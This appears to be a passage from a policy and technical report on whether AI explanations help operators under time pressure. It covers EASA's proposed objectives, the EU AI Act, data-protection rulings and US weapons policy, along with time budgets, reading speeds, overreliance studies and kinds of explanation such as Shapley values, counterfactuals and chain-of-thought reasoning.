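How much explanation EASA requires depends on the system's role. A display that helps a pilot spot other aircraft needs no special explanations, because existing rules on cockpit design cover it. Explanations are needed when software helps people choose, for instance by recommending a diversion airport, and when it acts on its own as part of a team with the crew. If nobody is operating the system, EASA sees no need for explanations while it runs.

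Under objectives EXP-10 to EXP-17, a company should decide which outputs need explaining and present each explanation clearly, in a form that lets the user judge whether the output is appropriate. It should then decide how much detail to give and when, let users adjust the detail if the system allows, and provide more on request. The last objective is to ensure that the explanation is valid.

Two passages in EASA's notes on these objectives are hard to reconcile. Under EXP-13, on detail, EASA says users in more time-critical situations need "concise explanations" because they cannot absorb long ones. Under EXP-15 and EXP-16, on timing, it says that in a time-critical situation "there will be no need or benefit" in explaining in real time. A designer would put a short reason on the screen under the first passage, but hold it until after landing under the second.

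One way to reconcile these requirements is to treat urgency as a matter of degree. A crew with ten minutes to choose a diversion airport could use a brief reason such as "nearest runway too short", while a crew with five seconds could not. This fits the wording of EXP-15, in which EASA tells companies to take time-criticality into account when they decide when to give an explanation. But EASA does not say where the line between the two cases falls.

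The passages may also apply to different systems. The second appears in a list of explanations given after a decision or action, so it best fits a system that has already acted. Even then, EASA wants the crew to know some things in advance. If software is about to lower the landing gear, for example, the crew should be told, because the change affects how the aircraft flies and could startle them. This notice covers what the system will do and need not include a reason.

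Even with these qualifications, "no need or benefit" is too strong. A pilot who has just heard over the radio that a runway is blocked could use a three-word reason to reject a recommendation that assumed the runway was open. It would be safer to omit an explanation only after establishing that the crew could not use it in time.

EASA is also unclear about what short explanations are for. EXP-12 is about judging whether the system's decision is appropriate, but in the note on urgent situations the aim is to help users "understand and follow" it. These aims can conflict because a short, convincing reason may make a pilot follow bad advice faster. EASA also suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detail. Those users are probably the most at risk of overreliance, so their trust is a poor reason to tell them less.

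EXP-17, on validity, comes with no suggested way of meeting it. A British air traffic control project shows one attempt, involving a digital twin, a simulated version of UK airspace in which developers can train and test AI agents that direct aircraft. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* (2026) explains how to show that the twin is accurate enough for this, and requires the agents to be able to explain their plans to the human controllers who assess them. It proposes showing the plans as the flight strips that controllers already use, and rejects displaying every branch of an agent's decision tree as unhelpful and impractical in real time. The project expects evidence of validity to come from the human assessments. A controller can judge whether a plan is sensible and whether the agent then carries it out, but neither shows that the stated reasons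 produced the plan.

Other objectives matter more when there is no time to explain a decision. EXP-19 calls for a warning when conditions make the system unsafe to use, early enough for the operator to act, and EXP-18 calls for training and procedures for handling such warnings. Under EXP-09, the company must provide a way to record what investigators need to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. EASA also counts what crews learn in training as a latent form of explanation.

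### What EASA has proposed since

EASA began turning the concept paper into rules on 10 November 2025 with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA says the notice responds to the part of the EU's AI Act on requirements for high-risk systems. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

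EASA's public statements about the proposal do not settle the conflict over urgent situations. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that explainability helps operators understand a system's limitations and intervene safely. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) said the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context", which could allow a short explanation or none. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a firmer position. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses.

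The proposal is more definite about retraining. EASA would not allow a certified system to keep learning during operations, and developers would have to introduce updates through a controlled, documented process. Pilots would then at least know when a system they were used to had changed.

In June 2026 EASA also published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds advanced automation, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post from mefby, reports that the opening chapters still distinguish between explanations for users, which should come at the right moment and level of detail, and the deeper technical account that engineers and investigators need. The post also describes "delegated oversight", in which a separate system takes over monitoring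 from a human. Such a system could be fast enough to intervene, but someone would also have to establish that it was reliable.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to aircraft only through aviation law, but directly to hospitals and emergency services. Its main duties concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists many of these, including software that classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for ambulances or sorts emergency patients by urgency. The program that listens for cardiac arrests, which Robbins uses as an example of one that cannot cause harm, would probably be high-risk in the EU. Many AI medical devices belong to a separate group of high-risk products.

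Article 13 covers the information that designers give to organisations using a system. The system must be transparent enough for a hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and it must come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances that create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. If the blood-pressure alarm performed worse for patients with a rare heart rhythm, the hospital should learn this from the instructions. They must also describe any features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable", so Article 13 does not clearly oblige a designer to build such features. Because people read the instructions beforehand, the need to act quickly in an emergency does not justify leaving anything out.

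Article 14 requires the designer to enable the people overseeing a running system to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies how much time overseers must have. Article 14 does require oversight to be effective, and a stop button is not enough if nobody can reach it in time. A designer could argue that oversight need only be proportionate to the context, so that limits set in advance are enough for a very fast system. But if the case for a system's safety depends on someone stepping in, the designer should have to show that they can do so in time.

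Lawmakers put checking ahead of speed in one area, the remote identification of people, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a system's match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where it would be disproportionate.

Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation after a decision. It applies when the decision is based on the output of most types of system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must explain clearly and meaningfully the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Suppose software gives an emergency call low priority and the ambulance comes late. The patient could ask the ambulance service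 how much the software influenced the dispatcher. The service might not have to explain how the model weighed the caller's words, which someone who objected to the model's reasoning would want to know.

A patient treated because of the blood-pressure alarm would probably have no such right, because medical devices are in the product group, not Annex III. The difference depends little on urgency or how much the patient stands to lose.

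None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the requirements were due to start (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter. Article 86 has arguably applied since August 2026, but it depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for deciding that are among those postponed.

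### The right to an explanation under data-protection law

European data-protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check, and the customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment.

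The court held that the firm had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the firm believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a plausible explanation that does not match what the system did.

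This right comes too late to help anyone during an emergency, because an organisation normally has a month to answer a request, and sometimes three. The right also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a hospital could reply that a nurse had made the decision. That reply may not always work. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. A patient's lawyer could argue that a nurse with no time to check an alarm also draws strongly on it, although applying a ruling about credit scores to a bedside alarm would extend it considerably.

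### Weapons

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it gives a civilian in a target area no right to an explanation. Lawmakers considered international law the better framework for military AI, and national security remains the responsibility of each member state. If an army lends its software to a civilian rescue service, the Act can apply to that use.

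The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires designs that allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive does not require an explanation of why the weapon selected a target. The president ordered an update in June 2026, so the text may since have changed.

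Most of the protection comes before a weapon is used. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions and retest them after changes. A weapon should complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions from the operator. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces receive them.

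The directive exempts some supervised defensive weapons from this senior review, including those that protect bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. The FDA treats a shortage of time as a reason for more outside scrutiny, whereas the Pentagon exempts weapons designed for situations where time is short. There are reasons for this difference. The exempt weapons are not allowed to select people as targets, they resemble systems that forces have used for decades, and they must still meet the testing requirements. But their supervisors may have the least time to notice a mistake. For other weapons, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent.

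The directive also requires AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical principles of 2020. One principle is that AI should be "traceable", which means that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates, and that others can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. This requires more than a log of outputs, but it does not entitle an operator to a reason for each output. The word "appropriate" leaves open how much a missile crew needs to know compared with an engineer.

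Software that only recommends targets is generally not a weapon system, so the directive does not cover it and the ethical principles matter more. But an officer reviewing its recommendations may have minutes or hours, and could use an explanation that a crew facing incoming missiles would have no time to read.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Who receives information | When | What happens if there is no time |
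|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision-support software (not binding) | Clinicians, if the software is exempt from device rules; otherwise mainly the FDA | With the advice and in the labelling; for most riskier devices, before sale | The software counts as a device, and the FDA examines the evidence |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 (not binding) | Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers | In training, during operation and afterwards | A concise explanation or a later one; EASA's wording supports both |
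| AI Act, Article 13 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The organisation using the system | Before use | No exception, since the instructions come first |
| AI Act, Article 14 (same dates) | The people overseeing the system | Before and during use | No stated exception, but oversight must be effective |
| AI Act, Article 86 (start date uncertain) | Affected persons who ask, for most Annex III systems | After the decision | The right is unchanged |
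| Data-protection law, as applied in Dun & Bradstreet Austria | Affected persons who ask, if the decision was solely automated | Normally within a month of the request | The right is unchanged |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Operators, commanders and, for many autonomous weapons, senior reviewers | Before and during use | Some supervised defensive weapons skip senior review, but not testing |
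| US "traceable" principle | Relevant military personnel | During development and use | No explanation of individual outputs is due in any case |

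## Working out whether an operator has time to use an explanation

None of these rules specifies how many seconds an operator needs for an explanation to be useful. A hospital buying an alarm, or a firm designing a cockpit display, has to work out for itself how much time the operator will have left for checking after doing everything else, and whether reading an explanation is a good use of that time.

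### Drawing up a time budget

Engineers who study nuclear safety have to show that a control-room crew could respond to a fault in time. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* sets out how they divide up the time. They start with the system time window, which runs from the moment the reactor shuts down to the outcome they want to prevent. They then subtract the time before the crew receives a cue such as an alarm, the time it takes to diagnose the problem and choose a response, and the time it takes to carry the response out:

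margin = time before harm − time until the cue − time to decide − time to act

A hospital could draw up a similar time budget for the blood-pressure alarm, starting from the median warning of 160 seconds. Suppose, with invented figures, that the nurse takes 15 seconds to notice the tone and reach the bed, 15 to choose a drug and 40 to give it, and that the drug takes 60 seconds to work. That leaves 30 seconds for checking. The wait for the drug to work is the largest item in the budget, but it is easy to forget because the nurse is not doing anything during it.

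In the quarter of cases where the warning lasts a minute or less, the nurse is at least 70 seconds short even without reading the explanation. A time budget based on the median is therefore a poor guide for the patients who have the least time, and a hospital that wants an explanation to protect them too has to plan for the shorter warnings. There may be no time for any explanation, in which case the hospital has to save time elsewhere, for instance by having some of the checks done before the shift.

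Estimates made at a desk may also be too optimistic. Guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, calls for timed demonstrations of the actions that nuclear operators take by hand during a fire, with staff carrying them out as far as possible. A hospital could do the same by timing several nurses from the tone to the injection, on both day and night shifts.

Enough time is only one of the conditions that make an action feasible. The *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire Human Reliability Analysis Guidelines*, which the regulator NRC wrote with EPRI, an electricity industry research institute, also lists enough staff, adequate cues, training and working equipment. For example, a nurse who has never learned what to look for would gain little from thirty spare seconds.

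### What it costs to read an explanation

Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a 50-word rationale takes about 13 seconds to read. Most adults read 175 to 300 words a minute, so they would need 10 to 17 seconds. Older adults read more slowly, and so do people reading English as a second language, including many hospital staff.

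Here is an invented rationale of exactly 50 words: "Pressure is likely to fall within minutes. The main reasons are a slower upstroke in the arterial wave, less blood per beat than ten minutes ago, and a rising heart rate. Signal quality is good. Similar patterns came before low pressure in six of ten patients in the test data."

A nurse with 30 seconds to spare could read this and have 17 seconds left to look at the patient. A nurse with 10 seconds would not finish the last sentence, which gives the alarm's record. The remark about signal quality, which might matter most if the nurse has just moved the patient's arm, starts about eight seconds in.

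Thirteen seconds is also best treated as a minimum, because the participants in reading studies had nothing else to do and did not have to compare each sentence with a monitor. Training in speed-reading cannot solve the problem either, since research that Brysbaert cites found that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without losing much of the meaning. A colleague could read the rationale aloud while the nurse prepares the drug. That would take about 16 seconds at the average speed for reading aloud, but it might delay the treatment less.

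### When reading is worth the delay

The time budget treats harm as something that happens at a single moment. In practice it often builds up gradually, so a check that fits the budget may still cost more than it is worth, and one that overruns by a few seconds may be worthwhile. A simple formula shows what the answer depends on. It is only an illustration, and nobody has validated it:

V = *p*·*d*·*H* − (1 − *p*)·*f*·*M* − *k*·*t*

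*V* is the net benefit of reading an explanation for *t* seconds instead of following the advice immediately. In the first term, *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* is the share of wrong advice that the operator catches by reading the explanation, and *H* is the harm avoided by catching it. In the second term, *f* is the share of correct advice that the operator rejects after reading, and *M* is the harm caused by rejecting it. In the last term, *k* is the harm caused by each second of delay.

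Suppose an explanation takes 10 seconds to read and leads operators to catch 40% of wrong advice and reject 2% of right advice. Suppose also that *H* is 100 and *M* is 40 on some scale of harm. The table shows three cases, all with invented numbers.

| Chance the advice is wrong (*p*) | Harm per second of delay (*k*) | Gain from errors caught | Loss from right advice rejected | Loss from delay | V |
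|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.00 | 0.72 | 5.00 | −1.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | +2.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 8.00 | 0.64 | 5.00 | +2.36 |

Every row uses the same explanation, which does harm in the first case but helps if delay does less damage or the advice is wrong more often. When 10% of the advice is wrong, the explanation neither helps nor harms at a *k* of 0.328. A designer therefore needs to know where people will use an explanation before judging whether it is good or bad.

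Shortening the explanation can help. With the numbers in the first row, reading breaks even at about 6.6 seconds, or 26 words at the average speed. A 20-word version would take 5 seconds and raise V to +0.78, but only if it still helped the operator catch 40% of the errors. If cutting useful words lowered that share to 30%, V would be −0.22.

The operator could instead spend the same 10 seconds looking at the patient. If that caught 60% of wrong alerts and everything else stayed the same, V would be +0.28, compared with −1.72 for the explanation. An explanation therefore has to be better than both no check at all and the other checks the operator could make in that time.

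In the 1990s Eric Horvitz and Matthew Barry worked out a more general calculation for engineers at NASA's Mission Control who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. If something went wrong while an engine was firing, an engineer had to decide whether to keep it firing, stop it or redirect the fuel. Continuing could destroy the Shuttle, and stopping too early could force it to ditch in the ocean. The screens were crowded with data, and every extra reading took time to review. Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, define the net value of showing more data roughly as follows:

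net value = EU(best decision with the extra data, made later) − EU(best decision without it, made sooner)

EU is expected utility, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The computer calculates both figures using all the data it has, including data the engineer has not seen. Extra data therefore has no value if it would not change the decision, and has negative value if reading it causes a harmful delay. The same is true of explanations. If a nurse will give the drug regardless of what the screen shows, an explanation can only slow the nurse down.

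Horvitz and Barry asked trainers to model what trainees would conclude from the same readings, so that the software could estimate how a less experienced person would act. A prototype used the simpler, expert version of the calculation to highlight critical readings in colour. The researchers report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, which is weaker evidence than a measured improvement in their decisions. Their method also concerns engine data, which an engineer can use directly, whereas an explanation of a program's output may be harder to act on.

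The cost of delay can be estimated similarly. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) defines the expected cost of delayed action as the expected value of the best action now minus that of the best action available later. Dividing this cost by the length of the delay in seconds gives an average *k*. This average can mislead because the first 20 seconds of delay may do almost no harm and the next 20 a great deal. In that case, it is safer to replace *k*·*t* with the total cost of the delay.

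### Whether people use explanations to check

The hardest number to guess is *d*, the share of wrong advice that an explanation helps people catch. In many experiments it has been close to zero. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this is because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone estimating the calories in a photographed meal gains little from a program's estimate for each ingredient, since judging those estimates is about as hard as estimating the total.

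Five studies tested this idea with 731 people recruited online, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, while people working alone in pilot tests were right 83.5% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the line could find the mistake.

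On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, it reduced overreliance. This fits the theory, because following a line through a large maze is much easier than solving it. When people got the route as written directions instead, they accepted wrong exits about as often as they did with no explanation. The most obvious display, in which the line turned blue after crossing a wall, reduced overreliance to zero, though only 15 people saw it.

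People also checked more when they had more to gain. In a study of 114 participants, overreliance was lower when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In another study, 76 people could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or earn less and also see an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for highlighted routes than for written ones.

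Anyone setting a transparency requirement should compare how long operators take to check the advice with and without the explanation. If the explanation does not shorten the check, operators have little reason to read it. But the mazes differ from an emergency. Participants who took longer harmed no one, and the explanations always exposed the AI's mistakes. A nurse also has far more at stake than 50 cents, but higher stakes do not give the nurse more time to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that common kinds of explanation, such as lists of influential inputs, do not necessarily show whether an output is right. They also mention a study in which clinicians had no time for such lists and asked for evidence of clinical validation instead.

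*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) reports what looks like the opposite result. In the study, 200 people read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, with an AI's suggestion shown above the text. About half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. The highlights made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions in easy cases but not in hard ones, where they may have made acceptance slightly more likely. The evidence is modest because the pattern was statistically significant for how often people agreed with the AI but not for how often they were right.

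The two results are compatible because "hard" means something different in each. A large maze takes more effort than a small one, but it has a single answer that anyone can confirm. Zhang and colleagues counted a biography as hard if people working without the AI disagreed about it, which usually meant it fitted more than one profession. Highlighting the word "patients" does not help a reader who cannot tell whether the person is a physician or a surgeon.

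Some urgent decisions are like the maze. If software rejects an airport because the runway is too short, a pilot can check this by comparing two numbers. Predicting whether a patient's blood pressure is about to fall is more like the difficult biographies, because the signs are ambiguous and the nurse has no answer to check the explanation against. Explanations are likely to be least useful for decisions like this, although these are often the ones people most want help with.

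### How long people look

Even a checkable explanation is no use if the operator does not read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025) measured how long people spent on explanations when they had no time limit. Participants saw data about 15 university students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the suggestion of an AI that was right 73% of the time, then made a final choice. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw the same reasons as a bar chart, a paragraph of text or highlights in the data table.

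The analysis covered 283 people, and in 45% of cases they spent less than five seconds on this last step. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw it did not follow it. This does not prove that they were careless, because it was the easiest case and the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice, so they had little reason to read on. Across all cases, people spent only about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

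This habit saves time, but it is risky when the operator and the system make the same mistake. A nurse who already suspects that pressure is falling when the alarm sounds may not read the line that would have revealed a faulty signal. Staff can rush through real warnings too, and often close pop-up alerts in hospital records within about three seconds.

Participants took 1.9 times as long with highlights as people who saw no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4 times as long with text. The text and the chart also made them more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it disagreed with their own. But for people with no previous experience of AI, the text gave almost no help in telling good advice from bad. Those who read it switched in 77% of cases where the AI was right and in 73% of cases where it was wrong.

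Across all formats, participants switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the last, no better than the AI alone. Spillner and colleagues studied paid volunteers whose choices affected no real students, and experts in an emergency might read more carefully. Still, a designer should not assume that operators will read an explanation just because they have time to. If a long text persuades people to accept wrong advice they would otherwise have rejected, *d* is negative, and the explanation does harm even when the delay is harmless.

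### What the formula leaves out

The formula omits stress, which could affect almost every term by making people read more slowly, miss more errors and reject more good advice. EPRI and NRC list "workload, pressure, and stress" separately from timing among the influences on a crew's performance, so a crew calculated to have enough time can still perform badly. Horvitz and Barry cite a 1965 study which found that people surrounded by distractions could not keep in mind and reason about more than two concepts at once. The 50-word rationale above contains at least four. Measuring *d* and *f* in a quiet room will therefore probably overstate an explanation's value, so experiments that impose deadlines are useful.

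The formula also assumes that the operator has only one alarm to handle. If three patients' alarms sound together and each patient loses 0.5 for every second the nurse delays, the loss from reading one explanation for 10 seconds rises from 5 to 15, and V falls from −1.72 to −11.72. The nurse might still need to read something to decide whom to treat first, but can't decide that from a rationale for a single alarm.

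Finally, an organisation may not know how often the advice is wrong. For the blood-pressure alarm, estimates of the share of alerts that were right ran from 31% to 85%. If *k* is 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, V is about 22 at 31% and 0.3 at 85%. The error rate may also be different for a particular patient, as in the example of the rare heart rhythm. The organisation can instead calculate how high the error rate must be for reading the explanation to be worthwhile. With the same numbers, it must be above about 14%, so the hospital can ask the manufacturer whether the rate for patients like its own is above or below that figure.

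## Choosing an explanation and checking that it is true to the system

Suppose a hospital has found that its nurses have 10 seconds to spare, and that enough alarms are wrong to make an explanation worth reading. It then has to choose which kind of explanation to show. The main kinds differ in what the software calculates, how long they take to understand, and what they leave out. An explanation that can be read in 10 seconds can still be wrong about how the system reached its output, so the hospital also needs evidence that the explanation is faithful to the system.

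### Models simple enough to read

The most direct solution is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use such models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. If a second program explains an opaque model by imitating it, and the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. If the two always agreed, the second program could replace the opaque model.

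One such model, 2HELPS2B, estimates the risk that a patient in intensive care will have a seizure. Aaron Struck and colleagues published it in 2017. A doctor gives points for five findings on a brain-wave recording and for a history of seizures. A total of 0 means a risk of about 5%, a total of 2 about 27%, and a total of 4 about 73%. Software chose the findings and their points from thousands of recordings, but a doctor who has the findings can add up the points in a few seconds and see which finding to recheck. The score does not account for other factors, such as a sedative given an hour ago.

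Researchers disagree about whether readable models are less accurate. Rudin called the trade-off a myth, at least for meaningful measurements such as ages and blood tests. The pneumonia research by Caruana and colleagues supports this. In their 2015 article, they also tested a newer kind of readable model, which scored 0.857 at ranking patients by risk, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A random forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.846.

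The case for simple models is weaker for images, sound and raw signals. A single pixel has no meaning by itself, so nobody can write a short list of points for pixels, and neural networks are usually far more accurate than simple models at tasks like recognising a ship. A buyer can find out how much accuracy a simple model would lose by asking the supplier how well the best one did on the same data. For the blood-pressure index, the answer might have been that a plain alarm at a pressure of about 72 works as well.

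### Dividing the credit among the inputs

When designers keep an opaque model, they often add a feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the output. The operator sees a few bars, some highlighted words or a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that contributed most. Prescience, the operating-theatre system that warns of low blood oxygen, calculates its list of risk factors with Shapley values, which come from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members.

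A system with two inputs shows how Shapley's method works. Suppose the system estimates a patient's risk at 10% with neither warning sign, 30% with sign A alone, 20% with sign B alone and 60% with both. For a patient with both signs, the method divides the rise from 10% to 60% between them. It adds the signs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the increase each sign produces.

| Order | Points credited to A | Points credited to B |
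|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| B first, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The screen would show 30 points for A and 20 for B. These add up to the full rise of 50 points, as Shapley values always do, and there is no mistake in the arithmetic. But the two numbers hide the fact that the signs are much more dangerous together. A alone adds 20 points and B alone adds 10, so if the signs acted separately, a patient with both would have a risk of 40%. The remaining 20 points appear only when both signs are present:

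interaction = 60 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 20

Shapley's method splits the interaction equally between the two signs, so a quite different system can produce the same display. For example, a system might estimate 10% with neither sign, 40% with A alone, 30% with B alone and 60% with both. Here the signs' effects add up with no interaction, and the credits are again 30 and 20.

The difference matters when the nurse learns something new. Suppose the ward treats patients whose risk is above 35%, and she finds that sign B came from a loose sensor. She subtracts B's 20 points from 60%, gets 40%, and treats the patient. That is correct if the signs simply add up. But in the system with the interaction, the estimated risk without B is 30%, so she has treated a patient who falls below the ward's threshold.

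A designer could display the interaction separately, as 20 points for A, 10 for B and 20 for the combination. With two inputs this adds only one number, but 23 inputs form 253 pairs, as well as larger groups. Calculating exact Shapley values for 23 inputs can also require running the model on more than eight million combinations, so software usually samples the combinations or uses a shortcut designed for a particular kind of model.

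The designer must also decide what it means for an input to be absent, because every living patient has a heart rate. Designers usually substitute values from other patients. A pressure of 72 might add a lot to the score compared with the ward average, but nothing compared with the same patient's pressure ten minutes earlier. Both explanations can be faithful to the system, but a nurse who doesn't know which comparison the software made can easily misread either.

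Heatmaps are quicker to take in than numbers but less specific. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German defence electronics firm HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a submarine crew using software to classify ships seen through the periscope. The software cannot determine whether one boat is military or civilian, so it displays a warning that it needs the operator's help. A heatmap for each label shows that a harpoon has pushed the result towards "military". The operator can see that the vessel is a fishing boat and that the harpoon misled the software.

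This is a manufacturer's illustration rather than a test with real crews, but it shows an attribution at its best, because the operator has knowledge about harpoons that the software lacks. The colour shows where the software found its evidence but not how it classified that evidence, so the operator has to guess that it classified the harpoon as a gun. The warning also appears only when the software's confidence is low, so a crew that waits for it will not look at the heatmap when the software is wrong with high confidence.

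### What would have changed the output

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have led to a different output. The software searches for a small change of this kind by rerunning the model on altered inputs. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the idea in 2017 as a way to explain automated decisions without disclosing the model, and the Court of Justice suggested something similar in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

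For the nurse with the loose sensor, the most useful explanation would be "Without B, no alarm", which takes about a second to read. It is true of the system with the interaction, where the risk without B would be 30%, but false of the system that adds the signs, where it would be 40%. The counterfactual therefore shows whether the alarm depends on B, which the Shapley values did not. An engineer can easily verify it by removing B, running the model and checking whether the alarm stops.

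But removing A would also stop the alarm, and a nurse who reads only about B may not think to check A. A system with many inputs may have hundreds of such changes, and the designer's software picks which to show. Some describe impossible patients, for example with a lower average blood pressure but unchanged systolic and diastolic pressures. People may also mistake a counterfactual for treatment advice. If the screen shows "No alarm at a pressure of 76", a nurse might use a drug to raise the pressure to 76, which would silence the alarm while the patient goes on bleeding.

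### What happened in similar cases

A system can also show the few past cases most similar to the present one, with their outcomes. It measures similarity by comparing either the cases' recorded values or a neural network's representations of them. The nurse might read that four of the six most similar patients had low pressure within five minutes. Reading this takes about four seconds, but opening the six records to check whether the patients really were similar would take minutes.

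Six cases give only a rough estimate. If four of the six patients had low pressure, the true rate among such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 90%. The display also does not show why the cases were considered similar. They may match the present patient in heart rate and age but not in the operation he has just had.

Past cases explain an output only if the system used them to produce it. Often a separate search selects them afterwards, and they may then be good evidence about the patient without explaining why the alarm sounded. Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2019 image classifier that classifies a new picture by comparing parts of it with parts of its training pictures, so the examples on the screen are the ones that produced the answer. Even so, the network's measure of similarity may differ from a person's. An operator may think two pictures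 of birds matched because of the beaks when the network matched the colour of the sky.

### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they give an answer. The model produces text one piece at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes part of its input, so the written steps can affect the answer. But the model also does a great deal of calculation to produce each piece, and none of this appears in the text.

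Operators who have little time may use such systems. In another of their scenarios, HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB describe a chat-style assistant that helps an operator find a permissible target while "implicitly" taking the rules of engagement into account. An operator would want to know which rule the assistant had applied and to what facts. A chain of thought could contain that information, but reading 300 words of it would take about 76 seconds at average speed. The assistant could write a two-sentence summary instead, though the summary might not match the chain of thought.

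Written reasoning is the easiest kind of explanation for a non-specialist to follow, and it can expose a mistake whether or not it reflects how the system reached its answer. If the text places a hospital on the wrong side of the river, the officer has a reason to stop. The danger is greater when every step is sensible but something else produced the answer.

### Goals, reasons and projected outcomes

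Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and elsewhere proposed the Situation-Awareness-Based Agent Transparency model in 2014 as a scheme for deciding what an operator needs to know about, a question that none of these forms settles. The model builds on the psychologist Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is nearby, understands what it means and anticipates what will happen next. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes its three levels of information about an automated system.

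Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and plans. Level 2 covers why it chose one option over another, given what its surroundings allow or prevent. Level 3 covers what it predicts will happen and how uncertain that prediction is. The display of a ground robot accompanying a squad of soldiers might show that the robot is heading for the bridge (level 1), that it is avoiding the road because of recent mortar fire (level 2), and that it should arrive in six minutes, or ten if the ford is flooded (level 3).

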